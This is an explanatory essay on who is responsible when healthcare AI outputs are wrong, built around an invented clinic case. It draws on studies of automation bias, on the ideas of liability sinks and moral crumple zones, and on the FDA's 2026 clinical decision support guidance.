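# Who is responsible for AI outputs in healthcare: recommendations, patient messages and operational classifications

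## The three kinds of AI output and the meanings of responsibility

Hospitals, clinics and insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) to suggest diagnoses and treatments, draft messages to patients, and sort messages, appointments and bills. An output is anything an AI system produces that a person or another system then uses. When an output is wrong, several parties may have contributed to the error, including the company that built the system, the organisation that uses it (the deployer) and the employee who read the output and accepted it. Who is responsible for the error depends partly on the kind of output and partly on what "responsible" means.

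In an invented case, a patient writes to her clinic through its website that her chest has felt tight since she started new tablets. The clinic runs an AI system on incoming messages. The system marks hers "medication question, routine", suggests a lower dose, and drafts a reply that tells her about the suggestion and calls the tightness a likely side effect. A medical assistant, an employee with no authority to prescribe, looks through such drafts before they go out.

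### Recommendations, patient messages and operational classifications

The suggested dose is a recommendation, an output that proposes a diagnosis, test or treatment for a particular patient. Recommendations normally go to a licensed clinician, such as a physician or a nurse practitioner, who may accept or reject them.

The draft reply is a patient message, meaning text addressed to a patient that AI drafted wholly or partly. The communication reviewer is the person who checks it before the clinic sends it. The reviewer may be a physician, a nurse or someone without a clinical licence, like the medical assistant in the example.

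The label "medication question, routine" is an operational classification, a category or score that an organisation uses to route, rank, schedule, code or bill. The people who use these outputs are mostly office staff: schedulers, who book appointments, and coders, who convert the record of a visit into billing codes. Sometimes software acts on the output without anyone reading it.

In the example, the three kinds of output are connected. The reply contains the dose change, so a reviewer who reads it for tone and spelling also has a treatment decision in front of her. The classification takes effect before that review. Because the message is marked "routine", it goes to the medical assistant's queue instead of to the nurse who telephones patients with worrying symptoms, so the person who reads the draft is poorly placed to see what is wrong with it.

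The kind of output depends on how it is used, and the same technique can produce more than one kind. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) use "predictive AI" to mean any statistical or machine-learning model that classifies people or gives them a risk score, whether it predicts missed appointments or recommends treatments. A readmission risk score is an operational classification when a hospital uses it to decide which patients to telephone first, but it becomes part of a recommendation when a physician sees it alongside advice to order a test.

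### The record, the inbox and the links between systems

The clinic keeps the patient's information in an electronic health record. *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits*, a page from ASTP, the US federal office for health information technology, describes this as a digital version of the paper chart. The record holds diagnoses, medications, test results and clinicians' notes, as well as insurance and billing information, so a physician and a coder can work from the same file. Authorised staff at more than one organisation can consult and add to it.

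Patients see part of the record through a portal, a secure website where, as ASTP explains, they can look up medications and laboratory results and, on some portals, request refills or write to their doctor. In 2024, 92% of US hospitals offered secure messaging, according to federal data in Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals made EHR engagement gains but key gaps remain*. The messages arrive in an inbox that staff work through among their other tasks. MedlinePlus' *Patient portals*, a page from the US National Library of Medicine (NLM), warns that portals "are not for urgent issues" and advises a telephone call about anything time-sensitive. But a patient can follow that advice only if she knows her problem is urgent, and the invented patient thought she had a question about tablets. Some urgent messages will therefore reach the inbox, and her clinic relies on a classification to find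 them.

Record systems also connect to each other. NLM's *Health Data Standards and Terminologies A Tutorial* describes a health information exchange as a network that lets healthcare organisations share patient information even if they use different record software. To do this, they need common formats such as FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which the eCQI Resource Center's *FHIR* page describes as a standard way for records, laboratories and apps to share data.

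Most American hospitals now have such links. ASTP's *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (2025) reports a 2025 survey in which 96% of non-federal acute care hospitals sent patient information electronically, 93% received it, and 94% could find information that other organisations held. Fewer (79%) integrated what they received into their own records. A label, meaning a stored category such as a diagnosis code or an urgency level, can therefore be copied from the record where someone first entered it into another organisation's records, whether or not it is correct.

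### How widely physicians and hospitals use them

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. AMA (2026) reported that 81% of physicians use AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023, and that the average number of uses per physician is 2.3, up from 1.1.

The AMA's full report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), gives the 81% as the share of physicians with "any awareness or use". This combines the 72% who named at least one AI use in their practice with the 9% who were unsure which uses their practice offers. The 2023 survey had no "unsure" option, so its 38% should be compared with the 72%. By that measure the share still nearly doubled in three years, though the figures are self-reported and the AMA expanded its list of uses from 15 to 17. The 9% also matter because physicians who do not know which AI tools their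 practice runs cannot check what those tools produce.

Nineteen percent of physicians said they used AI to draft replies to portal messages, up from 9% in 2024, and 17% said they used it to assist diagnosis, up from 12%. Physicians also reported using it for billing codes, charts or visit notes (28%), a category that mixes classification with note-writing.

A survey of physicians will miss much of the operational use of AI, because scheduling and billing staff are the ones who work with those outputs. Hospital data partly fill this gap. Chang and colleagues found that 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI integrated into their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Among hospitals that used it, the two fastest-growing uses in the survey were simplifying or automating billing, which rose from 36% to 61%, and scheduling, which rose from 51% to 67%.

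### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the medical assistant approves the draft. The patient lowers her dose and waits, but the tightness was coming from her heart. She is hospitalized with heart damage that earlier treatment would have prevented. Everyone at the clinic asks who was responsible, but they may mean different things by "responsible".

The scholarly literature is not much more consistent. *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health*, a review of that literature, notes that writers can use "responsibility", "accountability" and "liability" interchangeably although the concepts differ. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O": causal, role, legal liability and moral responsibility. It takes these senses from the legal philosopher H.L.A.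 Hart. The version below keeps the first three and narrows moral responsibility to its practical core, the duty to answer for what happened.

| Sense of "responsible" | Meaning | Who it could be in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Having produced the output | Being a cause of it | The AI system |
| Having the duty to check it | Holding a task or duty that belongs to a role | The medical assistant |
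| Having to answer for it | Accountability: the duty to explain and answer for what happened | The physician in whose name the reply went out |
| Having to pay for harm | Liability: the legal duty to compensate | The clinic, as the assistant's employer |

Producing an output is the weakest of the four meanings of responsibility. Porter and colleagues ask only whether something was a cause, not whether it was the main one. Under their test, a factor is a cause if it was a necessary element in some set of conditions that together were sufficient for the result. The AI system's draft meets this test, as do the assistant's approval, the clinic's rule that routine messages skip the nurse, and some of the developer's earlier design choices. Because so many things count as causes, finding one settles little about blame. The inquiry also cannot end with the AI system. On Porter and colleagues' account,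 it can cause things and have tasks, but it cannot hold legal or moral duties or owe compensation, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise than it does.

The duty to check is a forward-looking responsibility, attached to a role before anything has gone wrong. AI is creating more of these duties. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that many AI tools turn the clinician from a direct decision-maker into a supervisor of automated decisions. It is easy to write such a duty into a job description, but whether it is fair to blame the assistant partly depends on whether she had the time, information, competence and authority to carry it out.

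Accountability has a milder and a harsher meaning. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (2026) uses the word for the mechanisms through which people explain, document and answer for their duties. Porter and colleagues use it for deserving blame, which requires that the person was a cause of the event, could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a duty or an expected standard of care. Because the physician in the example never saw the reply, they may well owe the patient an explanation without deserving blame. That explanation can be hard to give. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Ethical Governance of Large Language Models in Health Care*, point out that clinicians remain accountable for care even though AI drafts and summaries can obscure where information came from and how uncertain it is.

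Separate rules determine who must pay compensation. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, a patient who sues for negligence must show that someone owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. If the assistant was negligent, the clinic may still have to pay, because an employer can be liable for an employee's wrongs. *What's my role?*, a 2024 paper on safety-critical AI, notes that this vicarious liability can apply even if the party that pays did not help cause the harm. The developer might also owe compensation if the law treats its system as a defective product.

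*Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* describes three ways a legal system could handle liability for AI. The first leaves clinicians fully liable on the ground that AI is only a tool, the second partly shields clinicians who reasonably relied on a certified system, and the third pays patients from insurance or a collective fund without proof of individual fault. Under the third, the money could come from a body that did not produce or check the output and does not have to explain it. When the AMA asked physicians to rank seven regulatory measures by how much each would raise their trust in AI, clear liability frameworks ranked highest on average, and 31% put them first.

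Responsibility can also be divided in other ways. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, a paper on responsibility gaps in medicine, sets out several from philosophy, including David Shoemaker's division into attributability, accountability and answerability. A review of hospital AI, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, distinguishes legal liability, clinical responsibility, institutional governance and vendor obligations. That list is useful for a hospital drawing up contracts and policies, but three of its four categories already specify who is responsible. Clinical responsibility, for example, belongs to clinicians by definition. In a dispute over the portal message, people disagree about who is responsible, so it helps to settle which sense of the word is meant before looking for the responsible party.

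### What it means to own an output

An owner is the named person or role that must check an output, may change or stop it, and answers for it. The owner need not have produced the output and may never pay for its errors.

By this standard, none of the three outputs in the example has an owner. The assistant must check the reply and may edit it, but the physician answers for it. The dose change needs a prescriber's judgement, and no prescriber sees it. Nobody has the job of checking the word "routine". If the physician owned the dose suggestion, the reply would have to wait until the physician had read it, which might be unwelcome in a busy clinic.

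*What's my role?* lists ways that assigning duties can fail: a duty may be unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. The classification in the example is a case of an unassigned duty. Duplication would occur if a nurse and a pharmacist were both assigned to check dose changes and each assumed the other had done it. A clinic may fail to communicate a duty by naming its owner in a policy that person has never read.

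Hospitals do assign duties over AI, but usually for evaluating models rather than checking individual outputs. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals using predictive AI held more than one body accountable for evaluating it, most often a dedicated committee or the heads of departments. A committee can approve a message-sorting model after careful testing without settling who checks the label it gives to a particular patient's message.

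## When a human review makes the reviewer responsible

A clinic that has not named an owner for its AI outputs can, by default, hold whoever reviewed an output responsible for it. The argument for doing so has three premises.

1. A human reviews every output before anyone acts on it.
2. The reviewer can detect errors.
3. The reviewer is free to change the output.
4. Therefore the reviewer answers for it.

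The hypothetical clinic could use this argument against its medical assistant. She looked at the draft, the dose change was plainly visible, and she could have edited the reply or withheld it. The argument's premises are meant to make it fair to hold her accountable because she had a duty to check. If any of them is false, her approval is a poor reason to blame her.

### The case for holding the reviewer accountable

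Armitage (2025) gives the best defence of this argument in *Response to Sun and Colleagues*, saying that a clinician who reviews, edits and approves an AI-written document is accountable for it in the same way as for one written without AI. Armitage was disagreeing with Sun, Miller and Hull, who worried that using AI to draft clinical documents such as visit notes and discharge summaries blurs accountability.

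His reasoning depends on the task. Documentation AI, as he describes it, only summarises existing material, either a clinician's notes or a conversation between clinician and patient. The clinician who approves a visit summary also conducted the visit, so she can see if the draft has buried the main point or made a tentative remark sound certain. If she is unsure, she can compare it with the source.

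Consistency is another reason for his view. A consultant who signs a letter drafted by a trainee is responsible for it. If the consultant could disclaim responsibility for a letter because software drafted it, clinicians would have a reason to read AI drafts less carefully than trainees' drafts.

Armitage's argument is persuasive for notes of a clinician's own visits, but he leaves clinical reasoning out of it, so it does not cover a suggested dose or an urgency label. It also does not fit the medical assistant, who has never examined the patient. Even for notes, the argument relies on the clinician's access to source material, yet Armitage argues that clinics need not keep transcripts of visits, since they keep none when clinicians write the summaries themselves. A clinician who approves a note minutes after the visit may not need a transcript, but one who approves a week's notes on Friday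 evening is relying on memory. Without a transcript, a patient who disputes the note months later has nothing to compare it with.

### The four conditions of meaningful review

A meaningful review is a check by someone with the time, information, competence and authority to find an error and change the output. The first premise depends on time, because a glance before a signature is hardly a review. The second depends on information and competence, and the third on authority. A reviewer can lack any one of the four and have the other three, as these variations on the invented case show.

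| Condition | What the reviewer needs | How it could fail at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough minutes to read the output and compare it with its basis | The assistant must clear 80 drafts before lunch |
| Information | The facts that would reveal the error | She sees the draft but not the patient's medication list |
| Competence | The knowledge to recognise the error from those facts | She sees the list but does not know which tablets make a tight chest urgent |
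| Authority | The power to change or stop the output, and the freedom to use it | She suspects the dose is wrong but may edit only the wording |

### Time and the incentive to skip the review

A clinic can satisfy the first premise on paper by requiring a signature. *An Evaluation of AI-Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* (Atiku and Olakotan, 2026) examined what clinicians say about the reading they are supposed to do before signing. It analysed 484 comments about patients' access to their notes and about "AI scribes", which listen to a visit and draft the note. The comments came from 120 threads on eight Reddit forums and were posted between October 2020 and February 2026.

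Many commenters took Armitage's rule for granted. One warned about hallucinations, which are things the AI made up: "as soon as you hit sign, that hallucination becomes your responsibility". Others doubted that clinicians do the reading. One complained that proofreading "is disincentivized in any model that rewards productivity above everything else". A clinician whose pay depends on how many patients they see loses money by reading slowly. Another commenter left most assessments and plans, the part of a note that gives the diagnosis and next steps, as the AI wrote them. A third thought that anyone particular about their notes would spend about as long correcting a draft as writing one. If that is right, some of the time an AI scribe saves is time the clinician should have spent on review.

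Atiku and Olakotan conclude that the clinician's signature acts as a "legal shock absorber" for the institution. The comments they studied support a narrower claim, that some clinicians sign notes they have barely checked, and give a plausible reason for it. They don't show how common this is, because the commenters were pseudonymous, at least one wrote as a patient, and the researchers interpreted arguments rather than counting how many people held each view. Some commenters were satisfied, including one who had never encountered a hallucination and another who believed AI scribes had made them a better doctor.

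Experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested it in computational pathology, where software helps people interpret images of tissue. AI improved performance overall, but participants showed automation bias at a rate of about 7%, accepting wrong advice and making errors they would probably have avoided alone. Time pressure did not raise that rate, though there were so few cases that the experiment could easily have missed an effect. It did pull participants' answers closer to the AI's when the AI was wrong.

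The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. The participants were not clinicians reviewing charts, but a clinic could easily create the same conditions, for instance by letting staff approve a draft with one click but asking them to fill in a form to reject it.

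### Information and competence

Two errors from Atiku and Olakotan's threads show why a reviewer needs both information and competence. In the first, a clinician saw a married couple after hospital care, the wife for an orthopaedic problem and the husband for recent bleeding in the gut. The AI's note gave both conditions to the wife. It "all sounded reasonable", the clinician wrote, and only someone who had been at the visit could have known it was wrong. Even an expert reviewer would have approved the note if they had nothing else to check it against.

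In the second, a note recorded that a 77-year-old man had started Kyleena, a hormonal contraceptive device. He had actually started Kerendia, which treats kidney disease. A reviewer who knows the two products can catch this error without having met the patient, but a reviewer who doesn't may not notice anything wrong.

Reviewers also defer more when an output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The review found that explanations from the AI system do not consistently help and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. One possible reason is that the explanation is another output the reviewer has to verify. For example, a reviewer who lacks the patient's medication list cannot check a fluent explanation for lowering the dose any better than she can check the dose itself.

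Experienced reviewers resist wrong AI advice better than inexperienced ones, but it can still lead them into errors they would otherwise have avoided. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The system was simulated and its error rate was high, so the figures do not predict how often radiologists err in practice.

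### Automation bias among physicians

The radiologists showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that tested for the same bias in 44 physicians in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a large language model (LLM), which is an AI system that generates text. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

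Physicians offered the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered the flawed advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of physicians in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

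The comparison group had good advice, so part of each gap could come from losing that help rather than from the harm of bad advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) comes closer to isolating the harm because it also measured how clinicians decided without AI. Its 259 clinicians made treatment decisions about patients with acute respiratory failure. Inaccurate predictions made them less accurate than they were alone, and they both overtreated and undertreated more often. Withholding the inaccurate predictions partly restored accuracy, but clinicians became more likely to leave patients who needed treatment untreated. They may have taken the missing prediction as reassurance, in which case withholding doubtful outputs can still mislead the reviewer.

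*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) is a newer simulation that came closer to a real consultation. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, with AI suggestions on screen in a randomly chosen subset. Physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without it. However, the physicians without AI could not look anything up, and at least one author is affiliated with the tool's maker.

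When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Physicians who could not see it still made the same mistake on their own 38.8% of the time. The difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). The cases were deliberately hard, and some probably misled physicians and the AI in the same way. Review is least useful against such errors because the reviewer would have made the same mistake without the AI.

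Automation bias does not appear in every study. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot assisted some consultations with real patients. The physicians' notes showed no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans between assisted and unassisted consultations. This suggests that the physicians were not simply copying the chatbot. But it is weak evidence that they would catch its errors, because the notes would also have been similar if the chatbot had mostly agreed with them.

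Clinicians can defer to advice from people as well as from machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as AI. Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whichever label it carried. This gives some support to Armitage's comparison between AI-written and other documents, but it also suggests that a signature on a trainee's letter was always a weaker safeguard than it looked.

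A clinic can help reviewers judge AI output better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians reviewed recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a colour-coded accuracy rating (as in a traffic light) that the researchers derived from three other LLMs. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Physicians in both groups had similar training and the same authority, so the difference came from how the researchers presented the output. In a real clinic, the organisation and its supplier choose how to present it.

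### Authority to disagree

The third premise is that the reviewer is free to change the output. This is false for the medical assistant, who cannot change a dose or the queue a message enters.

Licensed clinicians have the formal authority she lacks, but using it may put them at risk. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports on a UK project in which clinicians held mock consultations with actors while using simulated AI tools. Some tools only displayed information, while at the other extreme the tool dealt with the patient directly and the clinician could only approve or veto the result. Both the clinicians and the actors worried about what would happen when clinician and tool disagreed, and they all expected the clinician to be liable whatever happened.

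Suppose a physician overrides a recommendation and the patient does badly. The record now shows that the AI was right and the physician rejected its recommendation. If the physician instead accepts a bad recommendation, the mistake is at least shared. A physician who reasons this way has only limited freedom to change the output. Overruling a recommendation with confidence is also difficult when the physician cannot see what it is based on. Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) interviewed 40 clinicians, administrators and AI developers in one English hospital trust for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*. The clinicians felt ultimately liable for outcomes while relying on systems whose reasoning they could not follow.

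### A safer system with a weaker reviewer

An AI's accuracy, however high, does not settle who should answer for its errors. A calculation with invented numbers shows why.

Let the error rate e be the share of outputs that are wrong before review, and let the detection rate d be the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer catches. The reviewer misses a share 1 − d of them, so the share of all outputs that are wrong and pass review is e(1 − d).

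| Per 1,000 outputs | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate e | 5% | 1% |
| Detection rate d | 60% | 20% |
| Wrong before review | 50 | 10 |
| Caught by the reviewer | 30 | 2 |
| Wrong and passed | 20 | 8 |

Patients are better off with System B, if its errors are no more serious. To match it, the reviewer of System A would have to catch 84% of errors. System B is safer because of its low error rate, and its reviewer contributes very little. She reads 500 outputs for every error she catches, which takes more than eight hours at a minute each. She still signs for all 1,000 outputs, and under the argument from review she is responsible for the eight errors she misses.

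It is hard to see how she fell short of the standard of care on which blame depends. If competent reviewers in her position miss four errors in five, her missing one is no evidence that she was careless.

The formula also assumes that a reviewer never turns a correct output into a wrong one. If System B's reviewer wrongly changed just 1% of the correct outputs, she would add about ten errors to the eight she missed, for a total of about 18, compared with ten for the system alone. Something similar may happen in practice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with access to an LLM had a median diagnostic score of 76%, against 74% for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. The physicians used the LLM as a reference and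 did not approve its answers, so the trial did not test review directly, but it does show that adding a physician to an accurate system does not necessarily preserve its accuracy.

### Liability sinks and moral crumple zones

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, call someone in the position of System B's reviewer a "liability sink", a person who absorbs legal blame for errors that others were better placed to prevent. The term comes from the heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine.

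Lawton and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends when a patient with diabetes should start insulin. The clinician can accept the recommendation or override it, but may not know that the system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. The recommendation may also lead them to doubt their own assessment. Guidance from the National Health Service in England nevertheless leaves the final decision to the clinician, who may be held legally responsible for it. Lawton and colleagues compare this to driving a partly automated car. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot switched off less than a second before impact, leaving the driver formally in control but without time to react.

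The law makes it easier for a patient to sue the clinician than the developer. Writing about England and Wales, Lawton and colleagues explain that a patient who sues the developer must identify and prove a defect in opaque software, which is slow and expensive, while a negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence. The clinician's employer will usually pay, but only if the clinician is found to be at fault. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, a paper on moral responsibility, points out that a lawsuit can harm a clinician professionally and personally even if someone else pays. It adds that developers who never face liability have no incentive to improve their systems beyond what profit requires.

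Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how people misattribute responsibility to a human who had limited control over an automated system. The human takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Work on a clogged pipe cut off the cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open and water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in one critical tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known about the clogging for weeks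 and had kept the reactor running. Elish reads the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 similarly, as an accident that the design of the automated controls helped to cause but for which the pilots took the blame.

The operators did shut off the pumps, and Elish does not claim they were blameless. She objects that people treated the last human action as the explanation and paid less attention to the instruments, the maintenance and the managers. An inquiry at the invented clinic could make the same mistake if it stopped at the medical assistant's approval of the draft and never examined the rule that sent a message about a tight chest to her queue.

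### Whether dividing blame leaves nobody answerable

There is still a serious argument for holding the reviewer responsible. If the reviewer can blame the developer, the developer can blame the hospital, and the hospital can blame the reviewer, the patient may find nobody who will answer for the output. When one person signs for it, the patient at least knows whom to ask, and the signer has a strong reason to read it carefully.

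English law strengthens the reply. If a court excused the reviewer because no reasonable person would have caught the error, the patient would also lose the easiest way to get compensation from the employer, which depends on the employee being at fault. As Lawton and colleagues explain, the patient could still sue the hospital for its own negligence, for example in training staff to use the system, but that claim, like one against the developer, is harder to prove.

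This is a good reason to decide who is responsible instead before excusing a reviewer, though a weaker reason to blame a reviewer who could not have caught the error. Blaming that reviewer may secure compensation, but it does not change the queue, the missing medication list or the software, so the next reviewer will probably miss the same thing.

An organisation can also assign separate duties, each with its own owner, rather than treat responsibility as one quantity to concentrate or share out, as the reply does. A reviewer who had the time, information, competence and authority to catch an error is responsible for missing it, much as Armitage says. If the clinic gave her 80 drafts to clear before lunch, she still owes the patient an honest account of what she did, and the manager who set the quota is responsible for the quota. If a clinic cannot supply one of these conditions, it can send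 the output to someone who has it, such as a prescriber for a change of dose. It could also decide that an output is safe enough to release without review, but it would then be responsible for that decision.

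## Recommendations and the licensed clinician

The hypothetical clinic could have sent the suggested dose to a physician or nurse practitioner instead of its medical assistant. Recommendations usually go to a licensed clinician because they propose medical care, and the law already restricts who may provide it.

Clinicians need training to get a licence to treat patients and can lose it for poor practice, so they have a reason to take care even if nobody sues. They also owe their patients a duty of care whether or not they use software. They often know things about a patient that nobody has entered into the software, such as how ill the patient looked that morning. A recommended drug cannot reach the patient until someone authorised to prescribe it does so, so the prescription is a convenient point to check the recommendation.

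There are good reasons to make a clinician responsible for a recommendation, but they don't apply equally to every clinician. A dentist has a licence, yet a hospital would not ask a dentist to approve a change in heart medication. A better test than holding a licence is whether the clinician could properly have made the same decision without the software. Even a clinician who passes this test may lack the time or information for a meaningful review.

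### How courts judge negligence

A patient who sues a clinician for negligence must show, among other things, that the clinician fell below the expected standard of care. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) discusses this standard in England, where the question is what a "reasonable doctor" should do before accepting an AI's decision. Courts consider the guidance and rules of professional bodies, and have little other material to rely on because no body of case law yet applies negligence to medical AI. Phillips says doctors do not know what standard they will have to meet.

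The standard applies to the clinician's conduct, whether the outcome is good or bad. Following the software's recommendation is therefore not a defence in itself. The court treats the recommendation as one of the facts in front of the doctor, like a colleague's opinion, and asks whether a reasonable doctor would have acted on it given everything else they knew or should have found out.

Pulse Today's *Government urged to change law to reduce GP liability for AI errors* describes a case study from the Medical Protection Society (MPS), a British organisation that defends doctors against claims. A 69-year-old woman was taking warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, for an irregular heartbeat. She told her general practitioner (GP) about a short bout of diarrhoea and vomiting that had since settled. The practice had entered her recent blood tests into an AI system, which recommended a higher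 dose of warfarin, and the GP followed the recommendation. A week later she was in hospital with gut bleeding that required surgery and intensive care. She then made a claim against the GP.

The MPS calls the recommendation unsafe and argues that the developer should share the liability, but it accepts that the GP remained responsible for the prescription. Diarrhoea and vomiting can strengthen the effect of warfarin. The case study mentions only blood tests going into the system, so the GP may have known about the patient's illness when the system had no record of it, and the illness should have raised doubts about the higher dose. If so, the GP has a weak defence in saying that the software recommended the dose. The defence would be stronger if the patient had never mentioned the illness and the GP had asked about recent changes in her health.

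Ignoring software is not negligent in itself, but it could become so for particular tools. If professional bodies recommended a well-tested dosing tool, for example, a doctor who never consulted it would have to explain why.

### The US rule on independent review

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation also helps determine whether the government regulates the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as one. Its developer may then need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. In 2016 Congress exempted some "clinical decision support" software, which gives clinicians information or advice about a patient's care. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The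 software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about a patient.

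The FDA recommends that developers meet the requirement for independent review by stating which patients and clinicians the software is for and what information it needs. They should describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, including the data they used, so that clinicians can judge whether the patients in those data resemble their own. The output should also alert the clinician to problems with the patient's information, such as missing or corrupted values.

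The FDA's current guidance on clinical decision support (CDS) software dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued on 6 January. Developers previously worked under 2022 guidance, which critics considered far narrower than Congress intended, according to Snell & Wilmer's *FDA Issues Key Updates to CDS Software Guidance*. The law firm describes the 2026 revision as "not a wholesale reversal".

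One change is that the FDA now says it will not enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria for exemption. Previously, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, exempt software had to provide a list of recommendations. The FDA still interprets the law as not exempting software that gives one specific answer. Under the new policy, a program may, for example, recommend a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. If the program also analyses spectroscopy data (measurements of how a sample interacts with light) to diagnose the infection, the FDA will continue to regulate it.

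The FDA also changed its reason for excluding software meant for urgent decisions. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency used to discuss this limit under the criterion about supporting or providing recommendations. It now places the limit under independent review, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for a recommendation. Covington considers the overall approach unchanged and notes that the FDA still has not explained when a decision is "time critical", a term that the National Law Review says could cover many healthcare settings.

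In the FDA's examples, software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid enforcement, but software that predicts that risk over the next 24 hours cannot.

### What the rule assumes about the clinician

The exemption depends on whether the developer intends the software to let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. Nobody has to show that clinicians in a particular hospital actually do so.

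According to the guidance, a clinician may have no time to review a recommendation in an emergency. A clinic can cause the same problem by giving a physician a long queue of routine recommendations, but that would not make the software a device. The developer may have designed the software for careful use and have no control over the queue.

The rule also requires considerable skill. The clinician has to read a description of the validation data, notice if it included few patients like the one being treated, and decide how much less to trust the recommendation. Many good clinicians have little practice at this. The FDA's definition of a health care professional is also broad, covering pharmacists, clinical social workers, respiratory therapists and technologists as well as physicians, so a person can meet it without being able to order the treatment the software recommends.

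The new tolerance for single recommendations may make the clinician's review harder. A clinician shown one antibiotic only has to agree to it, while one shown three in order of preference has to choose, and the second option may remind them of an allergy or a kidney problem that rules out the first.

A developer could also use the independent-review criterion twice. The criterion first helps keep the software outside FDA regulation, because a clinician can check the recommendations. If a recommendation then harms a patient, the developer can argue that the clinician should have caught the error, since the software showed the basis for the recommendation. That argument is fair only if a clinician working under ordinary conditions could have done the review.

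### Blame for rejecting and blame for following

The MPS describes clinicians as being "left in a bind", because they can face a claim whether they reject a recommendation or follow it.

| | The recommendation was right | The recommendation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician follows it | The patient gets good care | The clinician ordered the harmful treatment and is the easiest person to sue |
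| The clinician rejects it | The record shows that the software was right and the clinician overruled it | The clinician prevents an error, probably without anyone noticing |

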